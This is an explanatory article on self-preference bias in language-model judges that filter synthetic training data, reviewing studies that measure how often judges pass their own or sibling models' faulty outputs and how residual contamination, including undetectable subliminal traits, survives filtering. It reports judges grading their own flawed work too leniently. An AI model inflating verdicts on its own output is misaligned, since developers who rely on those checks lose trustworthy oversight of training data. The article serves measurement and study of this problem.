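# Self-preference in language-model judges and the contamination left in filtered synthetic training data

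## How does a language model check synthetic training data?

Synthetic training data is text that one language model, the generator, writes and another, the student, learns from. It can consist of questions with answers, conversations, worked solutions, or step-by-step logs of a program doing a task. Generators make mistakes, so developers seldom train the student on the raw output. They have a language model, the judge (some papers write "grader"), read each example and accept or reject it, and they train the student on the accepted examples. The judge is often the same model as the generator, or a close relative of it, so it may show self-preference, which means that it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants, by more than any general leniency would explain.

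Developers turned to synthetic data partly because human text is running short. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reproduces a projection in which training sets use up the public stock of human-written text around 2028 (the median estimate). Collecting and labelling more text is expensive and slow, and scraped text raises privacy and copyright problems. Developers can also use a generator to produce thousands of examples in a chosen style, difficulty or subject. Training data for agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps) has to include every tool call, result and decision, which people do not ordinarily write down.

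### From seed text to student

Developers first set criteria. For question-and-answer data, they might require that the question makes sense on its own and that the answer follows from a particular document. They then give the generator a prompt and some seed material, perhaps a passage of text or a few human-written examples, and it produces candidates in bulk. The judge receives each candidate along with the criteria and returns a verdict. Developers discard the failures, train the student on the rest and test it. At some point people may also read a sample. Van Duijn and colleagues draw the process as a circle because the trained student can become the next round's generator.

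Developers tend to supplement the judge with checks that take less compute. Software can drop near-duplicates, badly formatted records, and text to which a reference model assigns very low probability. For code and mathematics, developers can check more reliably by running the program or comparing the final answer with a known one. This gives them a reference label, which is a verdict they can treat as true. Judges matter most for everything else, such as legal answers, advice, summaries, and long tasks whose result no script can verify.

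Some pipelines repair rejected examples instead of discarding them. CuratorKIT, an open-source Python library for running the whole loop (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), diagnoses a rejected example, rewrites it and submits it again. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment in which this method produced 19,940 accepted examples, while discarding the rejects produced 14,047. The rewritten example goes back to the same judge, though, so it only has to satisfy that judge.

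### Why generator and judge are so often related

A model family is a line of related models from one developer, such as Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model). Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Leakage* that models in the same family typically share an architecture and much of their early training data, and they therefore expect the models' preferences to be correlated. They also list two other ways a generator and a judge can be related. The two may be the same model, or one may descend from the other, either as a further-trained version of it or by training on its outputs. Models from different companies can be related by descent too, because a judge trained on text from another company's model inherits something from that model.

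Teams use related models to write and judge data partly because they want quality. Li and colleagues note that researchers commonly use the most advanced models available, GPT-4 in their example, for both tasks. The other reason is mostly convenience. A team that uses one vendor has one contract and one bill, and can use the vendor's small, cheap model for bulk writing and its large one for judging. A team running open models on its own machines may already have one model family installed and working.

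CuratorKIT shows how easily this happens even to people who know about the problem. Its documentation warns of "same-model leniency bias" and recommends a separate, stronger judge, but setting one is optional. In the sample configurations that do, the generator is GPT-4o-mini and the judge is GPT-4o, a different model from the same family. In the companion experiment, the generators, judges and student were all Qwen models. Other projects use a wider mix of models. *ClawTrack* (2026), for example, collects agent logs from models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, so any one judge could be related to only some of those models.

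### Comparing, scoring and ticking boxes

Judges work in three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. In scoring, it gets one output and returns a number. In rubric grading, it gets one output and a list of requirements, and marks each one as met or not met.

Comparing answers works well for ranking models and for preference data, where the student learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. It works poorly as a filter because one answer wins even when both are bad. A filter has to judge each example on its own, so filters use scores with a cut-off, rubrics, or a combination of the two. CuratorKIT scores answers individually even for preference pairs, and discards a pair unless the better answer scores above a threshold and the worse one scores below it.

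*FineInstructions* (2026) uses Flow Judge, a small judge with 3.8 billion parameters, to rate each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 5, and keeps pairs that score 4 or more. *ClawTrack* keeps an agent's log only if the task ended correctly according to the source benchmark's check and the steps averaged at least 0.65 on a task-specific rubric. The second condition is needed because an agent can reach the right result by luck. *Probe to Act* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to filter logs of web-browsing agents in three stages. The model writes a rubric from the task instruction, scores screenshots for relevance to the task, and then passes or fails the whole log.

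Raising the cut-off score rejects more bad examples, but also more good ones. The same cut-off can also be harder to pass with some judges than others, since a generous judge may give a 4 out of 5 to an example that a strict judge would give a 3.

### A worked case: questions on German law

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, set out to train two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, to answer questions on German law. An existing dataset of lay questions with expert answers came from a legal forum and had debatable licensing, so they generated their own from the civil, criminal and social codes and the constitution.

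The generator wrote questions at four levels of difficulty. Section 857 of the civil code, for example, provides only that possession passes to the heir. A Level 1 question on this section asks what happens to a dead person's possession. In a Level 2 question, a client who has inherited from his brother asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can access the belongings. A Level 3 question uses a short story in which an acquaintance carries valuables out of a dead tenant's flat and argues that the absent heir does not possess them yet. Level 4 questions require two or more sections of law.

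A reviewer model, which the paper describes as GPT-4-based, then checked the results. Its prompt contained one clause and up to five question-and-answer pairs, with an instruction to use only the clause. For each pair, it returned "Yes" or "No" with a one-sentence reason. A "Yes" required a clear question that the clause answers, and an accurate, complete answer that the clause fully supports. A pair got a "No" if it was vague, contained invented content or nearly repeated another pair. Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate a simpler baseline set, but they do not name the model that generated this one.

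Supplying the statute is sensible because the judge can check whether an answer follows from a few lines of text, without relying on knowledge of German law. The check still requires judgement. The sample answer to the heir's question includes the claim that he need not wait for court proceedings, but the clause does not mention courts. A strictly literal reviewer could reject that claim as an addition, while a more relaxed one could accept it as an obvious consequence.

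| Level | Candidates | Kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (what the clause provides) | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2 (client's wording) | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3 (scenario) | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4 (several sections) | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| All | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

Bashir and colleagues write that the rejections concentrate in Levels 1 and 2, where redundant paraphrases are most common. Those levels account for about two thirds of all rejections, but Level 3 had the highest rejection rate. The reviewer rejected nothing in Level 4, which has the hardest questions, and Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that it removes noise and keeps the rare, valuable examples. They may be right, but their published reviewer prompt has a slot for only one clause, while Level 4 answers rest on several. It is therefore unclear how the check worked at Level 4, and the lack of rejections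 there needs a second look.

The student models did improve. Gemma 3 12B went from 67.0% to 75.1% on multiple-choice questions about the civil code, which have fixed answers and need no judge. This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole but weak evidence for the filter, because the baseline set came from a simpler prompt as well as having no reviewer.

### What the discard count leaves open

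The reviewer removed 7,872 pairs. How many bad ones are still among the 23,905? The count cannot answer that, because every verdict has one of four outcomes and the count lumps them together in twos. The judge can keep a good example, lose a good one, catch a bad one or keep a bad one. Suppose that 8,000 of the German candidates were bad (an invented figure), and imagine two judges:

| Outcome | Judge A | Judge B |
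|---|---|---|
| Good, kept | 23,505 | 20,705 |
| Good, lost | 272 | 3,072 |
| Bad, caught | 7,600 | 4,800 |
| Bad, kept | 400 | 3,200 |
| Total kept | 23,905 | 23,905 |

Both judges would produce exactly the published totals. The false-pass rate, the share of truly bad examples that the judge accepts, is 5% for Judge A and 40% for Judge B. Residual contamination, the share of accepted examples that are bad, is 1.7% for A and 13.4% for B. The student trains on the accepted examples, so residual contamination is the share of its training data that is bad. That share depends on both the false-pass rate and how many candidates were bad before filtering.

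Filling in such a table for a real filter requires knowing which examples are bad, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted faults of four types in about 20% of their examples. They ran two filters, one that checked answers against the source passage and one that scored general quality without it. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator and their largest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the filtering caught 90% of the answers that contradicted the source but only 28% of the planted faults in instruction quality. Across all their combinations, the catch rate ranged from 17% to 90%. A single false-pass rate for the judge would hide this variation, since the rate changes with the kind of fault and with the model that wrote the text.

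These figures are odd because, with the same generator and judge, the two filters together rejected 63% of the whole collection. An example with a planted instruction fault apparently had a better chance of surviving than an average one. The paper describes this type of fault as resisting both filters, but the figures would be less odd if they covered only the source check. On either reading, discarding many examples did not guarantee that the rest were clean. Planting faults also leaves the good-but-lost cell uncertain, because an example without a planted fault may still be bad in some ordinary way.

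Many pipelines report an agreement rate instead, which is easier to measure but less informative. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 to cut 4,413 agent logs to 2,871, then compared its verdicts with those of GPT-6 Sol on 100 logs sampled before filtering. The two models agreed on 91%, but that figure includes any bad logs that both accepted. *Probe to Act* makes a more reliable comparison, checking its judge against programs that test whether the browser task succeeded, and reports 83.0% agreement. That rate still doesn't show whether the judge's errors were mostly good logs rejected or bad logs kept, which affect a training set very differently.

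### Three kinds of contamination

So far, "bad" has meant having a visible defect, such as a wrong answer, an invented legal rule, or a vague question. A careful reader with the right source could find these defects in the example itself, and judges are meant to catch them.

If the training data contains questions from the benchmark that developers later use to test the student, the student's score rises without a matching gain in ability. A copied example may have a clear question and a correct answer, so a judge applying quality criteria has no reason to reject it. Developers therefore check for copies separately. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), whose generator was DeepSeek-V3.2, first removes any prompt that shares a run of 14 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with the test set, Terminal-Bench 2.0. It then applies quality filters, which drop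 responses containing Chinese characters, for example. Bashir and colleagues instead kept all questions from the same section of a statute together, in either the training set or the test set. Exact matching can miss paraphrases, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that a generator that memorised a benchmark during its own training may reproduce it in close paraphrase.

The remaining kind of contamination consists of traits with no visible sign in the text. Li and colleagues describe students inheriting surface features of a generator's text, such as style, format and wording. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of the generator from data whose content has no visible connection to that trait. No single example is wrong or matches a test question. If a judge can't detect any sign of the trait in the text, it accepts affected examples at the same rate as clean ones, so filtering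 doesn't change their share of the data.

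## How can favouritism be told apart from correct judgement?

The simplest test for self-preference shows a judge pairs of unsigned answers, one its own and one by another model, and counts how often it picks its own. A high count isn't enough to show favouritism, because a model that writes better answers than its opponents should pick its own more often. A judge whose answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs should pick its own 80 times. If a weaker model's answer is better in only 10 pairs but it picks its own in 50, its count is lower, yet at least 40 of its choices are wrong.

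This problem already arose in the report that later papers start from, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the win rates that model judges and people gave six chat models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the data were limited. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not determine whether the judges had a self-preference bias. They added that a controlled test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Some later papers leave out this uncertainty. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), for example, lists self-enhancement (the 2023 name for self-preference) among the biases that this early work reported.

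The same study found that judges' verdicts depend on which answer comes first, an effect that any later method has to remove. When the order of two similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Researchers now usually ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and combine the two results.

### Counting only the judge's own mistakes

One way to separate merit from bias is to use tasks where a program can check the answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Their main experiment tested eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all released in 2024. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B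 to GPT-4o.

Models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each benchmark. To test whether those choices were justified, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, because a judge can't decide such a pair fairly on style alone. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in these pairs on MATH500, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time, compared with 55% overall.

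The first two figures can both be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one in a pair. Suppose the judge wrote one of the two answers in each of 1,000 pairs, only one answer per pair is right, and the judge's answer is right in 950 (an invented split). If it picks itself in all 950 and in 43 of the other 50, it picks 86% of its own wrong answers, but 95.7% of its self-picks are correct.

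The 86% matters more for a filter because it is the closest thing in a pairwise test to a false-pass rate on the judge's own output. It doesn't establish favouritism, though. The judge got these questions wrong, so it may well be unable to identify the right answers. A judge that gets 15 when the answer is 12 will tend to favour any solution that ends in 15, whoever wrote it.

Judges can also accept many wrong answers that they did not write. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 runs, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

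### Subtracting a reference label

*Beyond the Surface*, by a different team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used open-ended tasks: everyday instructions, German-to-English translation and questions that test truthfulness. A panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) supplied the reference labels. The judges came from other families, again mostly Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The paper's DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives the same answers.

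In one of their cases, subtracting the panel's score reverses the direction of the apparent bias. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered the same instructions, and each judged the results. The Qwen model gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins, while the Llama model gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so the Qwen model looks slightly biased towards itself. But the panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, and by that standard the Qwen model slightly underrated them.

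Behind the score stands a simple model of how a judge votes:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the true quality gap between the two answers and b is the judge's bias toward its own. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. An unbiased judge would pick the judge's own answer with probability σ(δ), so the DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

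Suppose the bias b is 0.4. If the two answers are equally good, the judge picks its own 60% of the time instead of 50%, for a score of 10 points. If its own answer is far better, with a quality gap δ of 3, the rate rises only from 95.3% to 96.8%, for a score of 1.5 points. Scores are therefore hard to compare across pairs of models with different quality gaps. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a scaled version of the bias, and they assume that the bias is small and only weakly related to the quality gap. The second assumption fails if judges favour their own answers mainly when the two answers are close in quality.

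A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't separate favouritism from an inability to tell good answers from bad. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7% when it judged its own answers against those of a model 140 times its size, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1% against the same opponent. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but random judging could also produce the smaller model's score. A judge that tossed a coin would give its own answers half the wins. If the panel gave them 8%, which is plausible against so large an opponent, the judge would score 42% without favouring either model.

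The method is also harder to apply to commercial models that don't provide the probabilities behind their votes. When Chen, Wang and colleagues tried it on Claude-3.5-Haiku, 51.8% of the model's verdicts favoured its own answer in both orders and 1.8% favoured the opponent's in both. The remaining 46% changed with the order. With those excluded, the model picked its own answer 96.6% of the time, against 88.0% for the panel. The researchers say only that the model may be biased, and their caution seems right because nearly half the sample was excluded.

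### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

Incompetence and favouritism come apart if the judge also has to rule on a bad answer that it did not write. That is the idea of Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, whose test they call the evaluator quality baseline. They begin by splitting the DBG type of score into two parts:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × I − Acc × (1 − L)

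Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. I is the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is the rate at which it picks its own when that answer is better. The first term of the score is the share of all pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second, which is subtracted, is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. The coin-tossing judge scores 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5, or 0.42. A judge that made both errors equally often would score zero, however many errors it made.

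Only I can reveal unearned credit, so Roytburg and colleagues work on that. They take each question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, according to a program's check or a panel. They look for a third model whose answer to the same question also lost to that opponent. The judge then compares this substitute with the opponent's answer, exactly as it had compared its own. For each question x, the quantity of interest is

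Δ(x) = s(own losing answer against the opponent's) − s(substitute against the opponent's)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the losing answer. If several substitutes exist, their results are averaged before the subtraction. In the second comparison there is no "self" to prefer, while the question is just as hard. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for substitute | Difference |
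|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

Without the baseline, this judge appears to have a 60% rate of harmful self-preference. But it picks wrong answers on these questions 55% of the time whoever wrote them, which leaves only 5 points for self-preference. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is found by dividing the variance of Δ by the number of questions and taking the square root. With four questions, the standard error is 5.4 points, so a difference of 5 points could be due to chance.

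The baseline shows that the tiny Qwen model was guessing. Using the answers that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released, Roytburg and colleagues found that it voted for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time. The baseline also reverses the ranking by size. Against the same 70B opponent, the excess over the baseline is about zero or slightly negative for the Qwen2.5 models up to 3B, then rises to 3.3 points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. The two methods rank many of the same models in nearly opposite orders because only the baseline method separates poor judgement from bias.

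### Four earlier studies, rerun

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four published experiments. Two are the Chen teams' studies, on checkable and open-ended tasks. In the third, by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged news summaries. The fourth, by Mahbub and Feng (2025), used reading comprehension to test whether paraphrasing removes self-preference. The reruns date from 2026, but nearly all the judges are models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows averages of the published results, with each judge on each dataset treated as one comparison.

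| Tasks | Comparisons | Own losing answer picked | Excess over substitutes | Significant excess | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, knowledge, code | 33 | 40.4% | +4.4 points | 16 | 12 |
| Instructions, translation, truthfulness | 14 | 36.4% | +7.2 points | 11 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 points | 1 | 2 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48.3% | −20.7 points | 0 | 4 |
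| All | 54 | 39.5% | +2.9 points | 28 | 21 |

The paper's best-known number, 89.6%, is hard to interpret because Roytburg and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the abstract, they write that 51% of earlier findings stay significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most of the effect survives. In the body, they attribute the 89.6% to the evaluator's uncertainty, and in the conclusion they say that only 10.4% exceeds the baseline.

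The paper's tables support its main text. For each comparison, they list how far the measured self-preference falls when votes for the substitute answers are subtracted. The average fall is 93.5% across all comparisons. Without the four on news summaries it is 89.6%, which is the share of the measured self-preference that other models' bad answers also receive. Across those 50 comparisons, the judges voted for their own losing answers just under 39% of the time and for other models' losing answers about 34% of the time.

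Some counts in Roytburg and colleagues' text also differ from their tables. The text says 44% of experiments show no bias or negative bias, but the tables show 21 of 54, or 39%. The text counts five such judges on MATH500, while the table lists seven. These errors don't change the overall conclusion.

A real effect remains, since 28 of the 54 comparisons are significant at the usual 5% threshold and chance alone would produce about three. In those 28, the excess averages 10 points out of a 41% pick rate, so it is about a quarter of the apparent bias rather than a tenth, although selecting the significant results inflates that average somewhat. The effect is concentrated in particular models. On MMLU, it rises steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B, and reaches 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.2-3B instead favours other models' wrong answers by 12.6 points.

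The 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 fell to 54.1% in the rerun, 20.0 points above the figure for the substitutes. Chen, Wei and colleagues count final verdicts and weight all opponents equally, while Roytburg and colleagues average vote probabilities. This difference in method may not explain the whole gap. The rerun lists only 20 wrong-answer examples for this judge, so neither number should be treated as very precise.

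### How equal are two wrong answers?

The baseline is reliable only if the substitutes are about as convincing as the judge's own bad answers. Both answers lost to the same opponent, but one may have a slip in the last line while the other is nonsense. If the judge's own bad answers are more convincing, the excess over the baseline will look like favouritism even though the judge is only responding to quality.

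Roytburg and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. They also repeated the checkable tasks using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and again using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B showed an excess every time, but its size varied considerably, from 2 to 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Roytburg and colleagues report that the estimate changed sign for two judges, but their table shows this for four of the eleven. The method can identify a strongly biased judge but can't reliably rank mildly biased ones.

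The rerun on news summaries is the least convincing. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own losing summaries 47% to 50% of the time, and the substitutes 67% to 70% of the time. This is probably because the substitutes were better summaries, rather than because the judges strongly prefer other models' work. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. The matching guarantees only that the substitutes lost to the opponent's summary, and they may have lost narrowly.

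If a judge also favours other models from its own family, using those models as substitutes makes its self-preference look smaller, because the subtraction removes part of the bias. Leaving these substitutes out changed the average difference by only about 0.3 points. Measuring family preference itself requires a design in which judges never score their own outputs, as in *Who Judges Matters*.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, take a different approach to the matching problem by looking for answers of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 2,000 answers from 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. The bias is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer in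 such pairs, minus a baseline computed from pairs without its own answers. A judge qualifies only if it picks the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores differ by 2.5 points or more, which should exclude judges that choose at random.

Scoring cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 or more for human annotation. The scores are the weak point, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues treat as noise. Many "equal" pairs must therefore be unequal. On deliberately difficult cases, the classification agreed with human grouping 79.8% of the time.

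None of these designs separates a judge's preference for its own work from a preference for a certain style. A judge may both write and favour short answers with headings. Because the substitutes are in other models' styles, the baseline counts this stylistic preference as self-preference. That is correct in one sense, since the judge's output does get more credit than it deserves, but the remedy depends on the cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having models judge selections instead of written text. When the selections had no author label, self-preference disappeared and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Whether models recognise their own text, and whether that causes the bias, are separate questions.

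### When the reference labels are wrong

For open-ended tasks, every correction above relies on a single model or a panel of models to decide which answer is really better. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their panel against people on 100 instructions, using answers from a 70B and an 8B Llama model. The larger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to people. The panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, but their disagreements largely cancelled out in the total. This supports using the panel for the DBG score, which uses totals, although a score of 2 points is still smaller than the 3-point gap between the panel and people. It gives less support to a method that sorts individual answers into winners and losers.

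Roytburg and colleagues report kappa values of 0.60 to 0.68 for agreement between panel members, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 74% agreement between the panel and people corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.43. The samples differ, and people also disagree among themselves (they agreed about 80% of the time in the 2023 study). Still, models that agree with one another more than with people may share some errors, which a majority vote wouldn't remove.

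Such errors bias the comparison if the panel makes them more often on the judge's answers than on the substitutes. Suppose the panel marks 100 of a judge's answers as losers, but 20 of them are really winners. A judge with no favouritism correctly picks those 20, along with 30% of the true losers, so its measured rate is 44%. If the panel also mislabels 20 of 100 substitutes, their rate is 44% too, and the subtraction removes the error. But if the panel underrates this judge's style in particular, and mislabels only 5 of the 100 substitutes, their rate is 33.5%. The judge then shows an excess of 10.5 points, caused entirely by the panel's errors.

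That is more than the 7.2-point average excess in the open-ended reruns. A larger share of comparisons also survived on open-ended tasks (11 of 14) than on tasks with checkable answers (16 of 33). Judges may really favour themselves more where quality is a matter of taste, but panel errors could produce the same pattern. Only human labels on the same answers would distinguish the two explanations.

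The opposite error, missing real favouritism, can occur when a panel shares the judge's tastes, because their agreement then doesn't show that the judge is correct. In the news-summary rerun, GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which come from the same developer. A panel of models from unrelated companies reduces this risk, but those models may still be related by descent.

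### Shared mistakes are not favouritism, but a filter still pays for them

The baseline keeps the question and the judge fixed and changes the author, whereas a developer choosing a judge keeps the author fixed and changes the judge, and the two comparisons give different results. When one model both writes and checks the data, every wrong answer it has to catch comes from a question it has already got wrong once. An unrelated judge will be able to answer some of those questions correctly. Roytburg and colleagues rightly subtract the model's disadvantage, because it isn't a preference for its own answers, but it still leaves wrong answers in the training set.

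For the same reason, "uncertainty" describes only some of the 89.6%, which also includes votes where the judge was confidently mistaken in the same way as the other model.

All the main experiments here also use pairs of answers, and Chen, Wei and colleagues leave the single-answer scoring that filters rely on to future work. The same subtraction is easy to apply to single answers if some examples are known to be bad. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of its own bad examples and 35% of equally bad ones by another model, while an unrelated judge accepts 15% of the first set. Favouritism explains 5 points of the first judge's 40% false-pass rate, and switching to the unrelated judge removes 25.

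## How lenient are judges toward their own and sibling models' outputs?

A filter evaluates one example at a time, so the most important measure is how often a judge passes a bad output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges graded one rubric requirement at a time, so a false pass means that a judge marked a requirement "met" when the output had failed it.

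Twelve models, nearly all from 2025, served as both generators and judges. They came from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5, and a pair from OpenAI, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-oss-120B. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated a ratio:

Ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

The ratio divides the share of its own failures that a judge passes by the share of unrelated models' failures that it passes. The denominator excludes sibling models so that any family preference doesn't hide self-preference. For example, a judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. But a judge that passes 90% of both has a ratio of 1, even though it is a far worse filter.

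The study used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with formal instructions, such as "no commas", that a program can check. For LiveCodeBench, which had 177 problems with 5,685 tests, the judge read a program written by one of the models and marked whether it would pass a particular test. Running the tests supplied the reference labels. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with human-written requirements, many of which are matters of opinion. Its reference labels were majority votes of five of the twelve judges, one from each family.

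| Judge | Accuracy, code | Own failures passed, code | Unrelated failures passed, code | Ratio, code | Ratio, formal instructions | Ratio, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
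| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
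| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

On code, eight of the twelve judges were clearly more lenient toward their own failures. The other four, Gemma 3 12B and 27B and Qwen 3 30B and 235B, had ratios that chance could explain. On formal instructions, eleven ratios were above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failures, 7 of which it passed. On the medical requirements, six judges had ratios clearly above 1, and four, including both Llama models, had ratios clearly below 1. No judge had a ratio clearly above 1 on all three benchmarks.

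Pombal and colleagues also tested other judging formats on IFEval with the open models. Pairwise comparison produced much stronger self-preference than rubrics did, while asking for a single score produced about the same amount as rubrics. Filters seldom use pairwise comparison, so its stronger self-preference seldom affects them.

### Why a ratio of 20 can mean few extra errors

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code but also had by far the highest ratio. This is possible because its own programs seldom failed. They failed 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which is a false-pass rate of 38.0% but only 2.3% of all its verdicts on its own code.

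GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high mainly because its denominator is small. GPT-5 passed an average of only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. At that rate it would have passed about 6 of its own, so the ratio corresponds to roughly 122 extra errors. The same subtraction gives 164 extra errors for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose ratio is 1.71, and 416 for Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio is 1.34. False-pass rates are therefore a better starting point than the ratio for a developer choosing a filter.

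Low ratios can mislead too. On formal instructions, Gemma 3 4B had a ratio of 1.03 because it accepted almost everything, catching only 2 of its own 143 failures. Its accuracy was still 89% because most of the instructions had been followed, so "met" was usually the right answer. On code, Qwen 3 235B accepted few failures of any kind, but its accuracy of 65% implies that it also rejected close to half of the tests that programs had passed.

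### Are GPT-5's mistakes just harder to spot?

A strong model's remaining bugs may be subtle enough that any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues found signs of this when they sorted the programs by the average accuracy of all twelve judges. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs on which the judges averaged below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

They then recalculated the ratio within groups of similarly difficult programs. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four main groups, and zero in the easiest, where it passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 7.4. Another check used only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. These results make a real self-preference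 likely, but the ratio of 20 overstates it. Even in the last check, as with the quality baseline, one model's failures may be harder to spot than the other's.

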